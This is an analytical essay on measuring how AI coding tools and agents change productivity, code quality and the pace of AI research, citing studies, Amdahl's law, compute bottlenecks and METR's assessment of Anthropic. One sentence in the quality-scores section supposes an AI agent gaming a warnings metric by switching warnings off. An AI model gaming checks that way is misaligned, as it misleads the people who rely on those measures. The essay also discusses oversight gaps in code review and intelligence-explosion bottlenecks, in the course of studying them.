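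The warnings rose mostly because the projects had grown. After allowing for size and other changes over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its estimated effect on complexity fell from 42% to about 9%. A company that subtracted output for every extra warning would penalise itself for writing more software. Warnings per thousand lines are a fairer measure, although wordy code lowers that rate without being better.

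*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) repeated the analysis for autonomous agents. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), speed rose a lot where agents were a project's first AI tool, but very little where developers already had an AI code editor. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% in both groups, so the projects that had already used AI lost code quality without gaining much speed.

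When GitHub released a trial version of Copilot in June 2021, the tool officially supported only five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, over the year before and the year after the release. With Copilot, projects added about 18% more lines and 4% more pull requests. Rework, measured as commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it, rose by 2.4% for the same number of pull requests.

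The change was larger for individuals. The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Newcomers' extra output partly displaced the work of the people who reviewed it.

The study's title overstates this result, since reviewing is also productive work and the senior contributors' pull requests did not fall nearly as much as their commits. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who was using Copilot, so something else that affected Python and JavaScript but not Java or C# may have contributed. The extra rework took the team time, but it happened before the code was merged, so it was evidence that reviewers were catching problems, not that debt was building up in the finished code.

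### Does code written by agents last?

GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code histories, did much to spread the idea that AI-written code is disposable. It examined about 153 million lines that developers changed between 2020 and 2023, and reported that two-week churn was rising as more developers used AI assistants. GitClear has a commercial interest in this finding because its tools measure churn. The trend also covers all code, not just code written with AI, so anything else that changed in those years could have caused it.

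*Will It Survive?* compared agents' code with human code in the same projects. Rahman and colleagues followed almost 650,000 lines in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Agents' lines were changed at a rate 17% lower than human lines when every pull request counted equally, but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that the share of lines changed within two weeks was 8.3% for agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot, 12.0% for the more autonomous agent Devin, and 9.6% for people.

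The follow-up study also ran the comparison in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents nearly always lasted at least as long as human code. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects, if each line counted as independent evidence. That number fell to 3, about as many as chance would produce, after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. One commit can change a thousand lines, and counting those as a thousand separate findings makes a result look far more certain than it is.

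How often code changes is less important than why. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code written by agents and by people in 182 projects for up to a year. Overall, the two changed at similar rates, but agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's lines. The difference between agents' and people's code varied greatly between projects, and agents' code tended to do worse where more changes were merged without review.

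That finding depends on recognising which commits are corrections. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they classified commits. But *Who Finishes the Job?* verified whether later changes really were fixes, and found a similar gap. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests had needed a fix, compared with 2.6% of people's. Agents' code therefore probably needs more bug fixes than people's, though how many more is uncertain.

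These rates are much lower than the 30% in the worked example. If 2.6% of the team's units had needed rework before AI and 4.5% did with it, subtracting the reworked units would reduce the gain only from 1.8 to about 1.76. Counting only verified fixes within a month is a narrow measure of rework and leaves out most technical debt, but on this evidence faults alone would not turn a large gain into a small one.

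The best evidence from inside a company is also fairly reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer and nearly did so within ten months. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. As developers used AI more, their reverts rose by a factor of 1.4, while their pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. But the share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so there were fewer chances to notice a fault. Counting reverts also misses code that works but will be hard to change.

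Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI tools. They found that 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and that 22.7% of these issues were still present in the latest versions of the projects. Without a comparison with human commits, it is hard to say whether either figure is bad. The AI tools removed slightly more signs of poor maintainability than they added (about 440,000 against 433,000), but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

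### Reasons to subtract less

Subtracting all churn treats healthy revision as waste. *Will It Survive?* found that only about 36% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, compared with about 33% for human code. Improvements and new features made up a slightly larger share in each case. If the rework shares in the worked example were churn, and only those proportions of it were repairs, subtracting just the repairs would leave a gain of about 1.66 instead of 1.4. Low churn doesn't prove quality either, because a bad dashboard can go unrevised if nobody uses it.

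A more fundamental objection is that AI also reduces the work needed for repairs. If a repair used to take half as much work as a new unit and now takes a tenth, the gain in the worked example rises from 1.16 to 1.42. Some technical debt may never need fixing, for example in a script that someone runs once and deletes. Tangled code may also matter less if an agent rather than a person has to untangle it.

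*Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences* (Shore, 2026) finds strong opinions among developers about rework and technical debt from AI, but little evidence. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to code that agents had written, and agents made the rest. A controlled experiment that He, Agarwal and colleagues cite found no penalty when other developers later worked on code that people had written with AI. Even an easy repair doesn't undo the harm a bug did before it was fixed, such as when a broken checkout kept a customer from paying.

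Shore suggests a way to find out without pricing the debt. A company can track the share of its effort that goes into things customers would pay for, such as new features, rather than into bugs, incidents and manual releases. When Shore ran an engineering department, managers recorded twice a week what each team was working on. Trends took three to six months to show up, but the method measures the extra work that the debt is actually causing. If AI does much of the repair work, the company would have to count the AI's computing costs as well as staff time.

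Quality scores are also easy to game once something depends on them. Developers can wait until the fifteenth day to repair a fault, label a bug fix as an improvement, or switch off a warning. An AI agent told to reduce warnings could switch off thousands of them. Even without such pressure, the most common issue Liu and colleagues found was code that catches errors too broadly. Some of this code ignores the error and carries on, which makes a program appear more reliable because people notice fewer failures.

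### Anthropic's claims about Claude's code

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, it reports that staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year. It also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. But a Claude model judged success by whether the session itself went well, so faults that appeared later would not lower the success rate.

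Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, although not all staff agree. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year. The staff who hold this opinion know both kinds of code well, but Anthropic has not published defect or revert rates alongside it.

Even if Claude's code has only as many faults per line as human code, eight times as many lines contain eight times as many faults. Anthropic's automated reviewer should catch some of them. In a test on old code changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later led to incidents on claude.ai. If it stopped a third of all serious faults, there would be about 5.3 times as many as before, instead of eight. The real increase is probably smaller, since much of the extra code is for internal tools whose failure does little harm.

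The retrospective test used mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had made. Claude might be worse at finding faults in code that Claude wrote, because whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to overlook it. Running the same test on recent incidents that Claude's code caused would be more informative. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which engineers have to spend time checking.

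### When the fault is a false result

In research, the counterpart of a software defect is a false conclusion, which might come from a bug that invalidates a training run or from evaluation answers that leaked into the training data. Rahman and colleagues describe an example from their own field. A program that sorted commits by purpose identified security work by searching for the letters "auth", which also appear in the "Co-authored-by" line that agents often add to their commits. The program therefore classed 29.7% of the changes to agents' code as testing and security work, compared with 18.8% for human code. The error didn't cause a crash and the result was plausible, but when the program matched only whole words, the figures were 3.9% and 3.5%.

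People also make such mistakes without AI. The Copilot study converts a coefficient of −0.357 into a 42.9% fall in senior contributors' commits relative to other people's, when the correct conversion gives about 30%. To tell whether AI has made its results less reliable, a laboratory therefore needs to know how often they were wrong before it used AI.

Some results are true but worth less than they first seem. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly in a later test on models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The agents would get full credit in a count of completed projects, but a quality-adjusted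 count would have to reduce that credit after the later test.

False results can also undermine later experiments. If a leaked evaluation makes a poor training method look good and the laboratory builds five more experiments on that method, it loses all six experiments and the computing time they used, even if it later fixes the evaluation.

A laboratory that wants to adjust its research output for quality would need to record, for each result:

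- when the team reached the conclusion, how much staff time and computing power it took, and how much of the work AI did
- which later experiments and decisions relied on it
- whether anyone has tried to reproduce it, and whether the laboratory chose it for checking at random or because it looked suspicious
- when anyone found a fault, and whether the fault overturned the conclusion or only weakened it

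The choice of results to check is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose a laboratory goes from 40 results a month to 100 with AI, while the share that are false rises from 10% to 25%. True results then rise from 36 to 75, about a 2.1-fold increase. Suppose also that staff used to notice half of the false results but now notice only a fifth, because they no longer have time to read everything closely. If the laboratory counted only the false results that staff noticed, it would find that 5% of its results were false both before and after, and would report a 2.5-fold quality-adjusted gain, the same as the unadjusted gain.

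Rechecking a random sample with the same care every year would reveal the change, but some training runs are too expensive to repeat. For those, a laboratory could borrow an old technique from software testing and plant some errors. If reviewers find 8 of 20 planted errors along with 12 real ones, they are catching about 40%, which suggests that there were about 30 real errors in total. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the true number is probably higher.

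## Why does faster coding not speed up the whole by as much?

Even if all the extra code were sound and none of it had to be redone, a company would speed up less than its coding did, because its staff also do work that AI has not sped up.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, and it applies to people too. Call the time a job used to take 1. A share p of that time went on work that AI makes s times faster, so this part now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

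speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A tenfold speedup is realistic for some tasks. Anthropic describes an engineer who had Claude work on a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude did in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. If coding is 30% of a job and becomes ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, a speedup of about 1.37. If coding is 80% of the job, the new time is 0.28 of the old and the speedup is about 3.6.

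If coding took no time at all, the overall speedup would be 1.43 in the first case and 5 in the second. The closer a team gets to that limit, the less it gains from even faster coding. In the second case, the work that AI didn't speed up grew from 20% of the total time to 71%. Making the coding ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.8, but doing everything else twice as fast instead would raise it to 5.6.

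Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks stay the same and that people do them one after another, but in real work tasks overlap. If a researcher's current experiment occupies the chips until Friday and she writes the code for the next one in the meantime, coding faster won't get her the next result any sooner. But if an agent writes the code while she is in a meeting, the coding takes almost none of her time, even if the agent is no faster than she is.

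The rest of the work can also grow. Suppose reviewing code was a tenth of the job in the first example, and it doubles because there is more code to review. The new time is then 0.83 instead of 0.73, and the speedup falls from 1.37 to 1.20.

### What programmers do besides coding

Fred Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* is to schedule a third of a software project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. With that split, the project would go only 1.2 times as fast even if coding took no time.

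A later survey also found that developers spend only a minority of their time coding. André Meyer and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 developers at Microsoft and reported in 2019 that they spent about 15% of a typical day writing code, roughly as much as they spent in meetings. They spent about another 22% fixing bugs and testing. If AI made coding, bug fixing and testing ten times faster, developers would finish the day's work about 1.5 times faster. AI researchers may code more than this. Kwa assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, in which case faster coding could at most double their overall speed.

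Brooks's better-known argument is that larger teams need more communication. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of ten has 45. New people also have to learn the project from those already on it, so adding staff to a late project makes it later. If five people with AI can do the work of ten, they avoid some of this overhead because they have 35 fewer pairs, a gain that Amdahl's formula leaves out.

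In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Brooks separated the difficulty of deciding exactly what a program should do from the difficulty of expressing it in code. He argued that eliminating the second difficulty could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it had been taking more than nine tenths of their effort. Amdahl's law gives the same result when s is infinite.

His argument is weaker against AI than against the better languages and tools he had in mind, because AI also helps with some of the decisions. Anthropic reports that its engineers can now give Claude a goal without specifying the method. So p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is growing along with s, the speedup on that share, and p matters more. With a tenfold s, raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the overall speedup from 1.37 to 3.6. If p stayed at 0.3, no increase in s could raise the overall speedup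 above 1.43.

### The queue moves to review

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human review "has become a new bottleneck" since its staff began to merge more code. The company has a similar problem outside engineering, where staff working with its models come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined how people reviewed code in open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in the first quarter of 2024, when the researchers could detect no use of AI agents. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes in which the researchers found no sign of AI, as in 2024. But reviewers wrote only 46% as many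 comments per thousand lines on these changes as they did in 2024, and 36% as many on changes with signs of AI.

Each contributor produced nearly three times as much code, and each line drew between a third and a half as many review comments as before. Each contributor therefore received about as many comments as before, or slightly more. This is a rough calculation because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. There are also less worrying explanations for the drop in comments per line. Wordier code would get fewer comments per line, and an automated reviewer may have caught some problems before a person looked.

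Bodkin and colleagues measured how much people commented, not how long changes waited, so their data can't show that review is slowing anyone down. They suggest that reviewers may be keeping the queue short by reading less, which would count as faster review if only time were measured. Human comments also became rarer at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, admits he barely looks at raw code any more.

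Their remedy is to have independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the auditors halt any release that depends on it. Auditing a random sample limits the work involved. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and each meeting might last up to 90 minutes. But the work that auditors stop has to wait while someone learns how it functions, which would use up some of the time saved by skimming.

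### Which list of tasks?

Amdahl's law understates the gain when people respond to faster coding by doing more of it. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and does only two things, analysing experiments and building dashboards:

| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Number per week before AI | Number per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dashboard | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 |

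AI's speedup has two correct values for her, depending on which week's work is measured. Her old week's work took 40 hours by hand and would take 16.5 with AI, so AI makes her 2.4 times faster at it. Her new week's work takes 40 hours with AI and would take 192 by hand, so AI makes her 4.8 times faster at it.

Statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation. If televisions become much cheaper, people buy more of them, so prices fall more when measured with this year's shopping basket than with last year's. Economists usually assume that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two results.

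The researcher could have repeated her old week in 16.5 hours and used the remaining time to do more of the same work, so she gained at least 2.4-fold. Nobody with 192 hours and no AI would spend 128 of them on dashboards. She could produce equally valuable work by hand in less time, so she gained less than 4.8-fold. If the value of her work follows the formula Kwa used, with four fifths of the weight on analyses, her gain is 2^0.8 × 16^0.2, or about 3-fold.

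Both limits depend on her spending her time well. If she builds 16 dashboards because it is fun, and they are worth no more than the single one was, the value of her week has not even doubled.

Published questions about uplift use different lists. Anthropic asked staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which is the old list. Redwood Research's "current work acceleration" uses the new list, because it measures how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. A careful answer to Anthropic's question should understate total uplift, because it omits the value of new projects. But people tend to overestimate their own speedup, and that is probably the larger error. In a later assessment for Anthropic, METR suspected that the fourfold reports were too high.

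The choice of list also explains how Kwa could estimate an uplift of about 2.5 for researchers who once spent half their time coding, even though Amdahl's law caps it at 2. With the old mix of work, the amount of code they wrote could also have at most doubled. It rose eightfold, so the mix must have changed.

### When experiments need chips

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power, or compute. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten test runs a month, and AI helps its staff come up with 40 ideas a month instead of 10. If every idea needs a full run and nobody can tell beforehand which are good, the extra 30 ideas don't help, because the laboratory can still test only ten. Labour and compute are then complements, like bicycle frames and wheels. But if staff use their extra time to discard weak ideas, or to find out what they need from runs a tenth of the size, labour can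 replace some of the compute, which makes the two substitutes.

Economists describe the degree of substitution with a number, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. The usual formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L, is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

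where γ is the weight on compute. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used for code. The table shows what happens to research effort if the chips stay the same, both weights are one half, and AI multiplies labour by 4 or by 40:

| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 40 | Labour without limit |
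|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.3 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 15 | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with compute corresponding to the part of the work that doesn't get faster. If labour rises fourfold, the exact value of σ makes only a moderate difference unless it is close to zero, but if labour rises fortyfold, it makes an enormous difference. A company could therefore go through the early stages of automation without learning whether compute will stop it later.

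### Two estimates from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. In that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, labour and compute must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

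But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. The largest models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

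We can't tell from these data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although the second version is meant to study that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has better data, but allowing for the size of the largest training runs completely changed its answer, which should not have happened if it were the right model.

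Whether σ is above or below 1 matters most for the idea that AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this is at least plausible. If σ is below 1, it would happen only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, and in that case human researchers alone could produce the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Compute limits may well be weaker than they look. Researchers can learn more from each run by putting more labour into choosing and designing experiments. They can also extrapolate from small runs to large ones. If a run at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat the skill of extrapolating as fixed, which is reasonable for the past. If AI were better at it than people, extra AI labour would in effect create more experiments,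 and even the pessimistic version of their model would no longer imply a hard limit.

Labour can also save compute directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Each run then needs less compute, but if a company uses the savings to train a larger model, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

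Compute can also limit research in ways that neither estimate covers. AI agents run on chips, so a company that wants more AI labour may have to take chips away from the experiments those agents would run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments, agents and final training runs as separate uses of compute, and a shortage in any of them could hold back progress. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility of a strong bottleneck in experiments and left the question to future research.

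### How much uplift would double the pace?

In its April system card, Anthropic said that a fourfold productivity uplift among its staff did not mean fourfold progress, because testing promising ideas at scale still required compute. It put the overall progress multiplier below 2 and estimated, without publishing the calculation, that reaching 2 through staff productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold.

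Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, was very sceptical of this. On his model the pace doubles when staff work about 5.3 times as fast, and he expected a 40-fold speedup to do much more than double it. He also read the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about an eightfold speedup. His own model is a simplified version of theirs with somewhat different constants:

pace of AI R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

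pace of AI progress = ⅔ × pace of AI R&D + ⅓

The final third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. To double the total rate of progress, AI R&D therefore has to go 2.5 times as fast, which requires staff to work about 5.3 times as fast (5.3^0.55 is about 2.5). A 40-fold staff speedup would make total progress about 5.4 times as fast.

The exponent on labour has a large effect on the answer. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. Keeping the rest of his model, each exponent implies:

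| Exponent on labour | Speedup of labour that doubles the pace | Progress multiplier at a fourfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 0.44 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 1.3 |

Anthropic's figure therefore corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, a little below the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. A different kind of formula, with σ at about 0.55 instead of 1 and Greenblatt's original weights, could also produce it. Doubling the pace would still take a speedup of about 40, but a fourfold speedup would multiply the pace by 1.5 instead of 1.3. With σ at 0.5 or less, no speedup of labour would double the pace.

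The share of progress that comes from larger training runs matters less. Greenblatt's doubling point would fall from 5.3 to 3.5 if larger runs contributed nothing, and rise to 7.4 if they contributed half.

Some of the disagreement may be about what "uplift" means. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 covers everything staff do, while Anthropic was writing about productivity on individual tasks. By Amdahl's law, a 40-fold speedup on tasks that made up 80% of the old week speeds up the whole week only about 4.5 times, so on that reading the two nearly agree. Greenblatt also suggested that Anthropic might have meant a future survey in which staff report a 40-fold gain without any precise definition in mind. He did not object to that version, but asked the company to make clear which it meant.

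These figures all describe the pace of progress at a given moment. Greenblatt's model leaves out the fact that ideas tend to get harder to find, so a laboratory might need its labour to keep speeding up to sustain a doubled pace. Parallel work also has diminishing returns because researchers duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call stepping on toes. An AI that adds the equivalent of many more staff would therefore speed up progress less than one that makes the existing staff faster.

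Anthropic's April estimate now looks too pessimistic, unless something other than staff productivity was speeding up its research. By August its private central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and nobody has suggested that uplift was anywhere near 40 by then. Greenblatt's constants don't easily fit the August estimate either, because an uplift between 1.5 and 3, the range that best fits the evidence from March, would give a progress multiplier of only about 1.2 to 1.55.

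## Where does machine learning research differ from software?

Greenblatt's model uses how fast people work to calculate how fast AI should improve. METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, instead measured how fast the company's models were improving. Few software companies can do the same, because there is no standard test of how good an online shop's software is, let alone one that its competitors also take. Being able to score the models is the biggest advantage AI research has over software for anyone trying to measure it. But several differences make research harder to measure, and scoring the models helps with only some of them.

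### The value of an answer

Programmers usually know what they have to build and find out fairly soon whether it works. Researchers produce knowledge, and its value depends on what the laboratory would have done without it.

Suppose a laboratory is considering a new method for its next large training run. The method costs $2 million to use and has an even chance of being worth $5 million or nothing. The average gain is $500,000, so the laboratory would use it. A small experiment could show beforehand whether the method works. A positive result would not change the laboratory's decision, so the experiment's value comes entirely from the even chance of a negative result. That result would save $2 million, which makes the experiment worth $1 million on average.

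If the method had only a 30% chance of working, the laboratory would have rejected it, so only a positive result would have been worth anything. The same finding can therefore be valuable or worthless depending on what people believed beforehand. Nobody could write a table of points for experimental results like Albrecht's, which gave every average input 4 points.

### Why the average idea is misleading

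Research is also harder to measure because a few ideas can produce most of the gain. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas in a typical year. One doubles the efficiency of training, nine improve it by 2% each and 90 do nothing. Together they make training about 2.4 times as efficient (2 × 1.02^9). That averages a little under 1% per idea, although none of the ideas improved efficiency by that amount.

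Now suppose AI lets the staff test three times as many ideas, but the extra ones are all of the ordinary kind:

| Year | Ideas that double efficiency | Ideas that add 2% | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year, 100 ideas | 1 | 9 | 2.4 times |
| Year with AI, 300 ideas | 1 | 27 | 3.4 times |
| Lucky year without AI, 100 ideas | 2 | 9 | 4.8 times |
| Unlucky year without AI, 100 ideas | 0 | 9 | 1.2 times |

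The number of experiments tripled, but luck affects how many big ideas a year produces more than AI does. If big ideas arrive at random, about once a year on average, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. Comparing one year before AI with one year after would therefore reveal very little about AI's contribution.

Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. During those years, tripling the number of ordinary improvements would raise the gain from 20% to 71%, so the volume of work would be a fairly good guide to progress. However, Anthropic gives no figure for how much past progress came from each kind of idea. A count of experiments also can't show whether the next big idea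 has arrived.

### AI that grades AI

No earlier programming tool helped measure its own effect, but Claude now rates the tasks in Anthropic's automation index and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. AI also helps people outside Anthropic with this work. METR used the free tokens it got from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) tries other readings of METR's main graph, using new versions that Claude Opus 5.5 drew.

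AI can make measurement easier by reading thousands of sessions that no person would have time for. It is also fairly safe to use for analysing data, since someone else can repeat the calculation, but using it to grade research is riskier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people when METR recently had them score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Judging whether a researcher made a good decision is probably more like scoring a philosophical argument than checking whether a program runs.

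### A test of research judgment

Anthropic has nevertheless tried to measure judgment. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher followed a direction that led nowhere before the session got back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

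Such a test captures how efficiently a researcher finds the answer, which no count of work can. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new setting is crashing the training run and spends three days on twelve test runs before finding a corrupt data file. Someone who checked the data first would have needed one run and an afternoon. The first researcher would score higher on a count of experiments, tokens or lines of code, and the two would score the same on a count of solved problems.

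Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so, as it acknowledges, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose badly in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model would choose well in about 90 of the researcher's 100 bad decisions, despite being no better overall. In practice, a moment that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so an equally good model would score below 90%, though it might well score above 64%.

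Anthropic puts more weight on the trend, which it calls an early signal. With 129 moments, the rise of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of up to about 12 points either way. Selection may also explain part of the rise. The researchers were already working with Claude in these sessions, probably with models such as Opus 4.5, so the sample consists of moments when those models failed to prevent a detour. A later model could do better on these moments just by making different mistakes.

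The comparison is also skewed because the judge had the outcome of the researcher's step but could only predict the outcome of Claude's. Hindsight also penalizes good decisions that turn out badly, such as checking the most likely cause first when the cause is something else. Anthropic could reduce both problems by choosing moments at random and having researchers compare the two steps without knowing the outcome or which step came from Claude.

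### Scoring the product

AI labs can measure the quality of their models much more directly than the quality of their decisions. Software companies argued for years about what counted as output, but AI developers broadly agree that a better model answers more questions correctly, and they can test every model on the same questions.

Any one test is too easy for some models and too hard for others, so researchers combine many of them. Epoch AI did this for mathematics with a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

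1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is three units higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives every model an ability score, even if some models never took the same test. Epoch AI then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match its broader Epoch Capabilities Index.

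The compute needed to reach a given score is another useful measure, because it separates progress due to better methods from progress due to more chips. If a laboratory needed 4 × 10^25 operations to reach a score last year and 1 × 10^25 to reach the same score this year, its methods became four times as efficient.

Outsiders can't measure this well, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. If outsiders in the example knew last year's figure but thought this year's was 2 × 10^25, they would find only a twofold improvement. An error of the same proportion in both years would cancel out.

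This measure doesn't show why the methods improved, though. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a laboratory could improve its methods faster by giving researchers more chips, without any help from AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the fullest attempt so far to measure acceleration from outcomes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed staff and studied internal records, but did not try the unreleased models.

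METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR dated each model by when most employees could first use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team agreed with METR's overall figure of about twice the earlier rate. Brinsa notes that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

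METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

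### From scores to a rate

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Difficulty matters so much because points on the index, unlike centimetres, have no fixed size. According to dprkay, Anthropic's scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. If the gaps between the hardest questions are only half as large as the index assumes, the recent rise would be 14.5 points a year, and there would be no acceleration.

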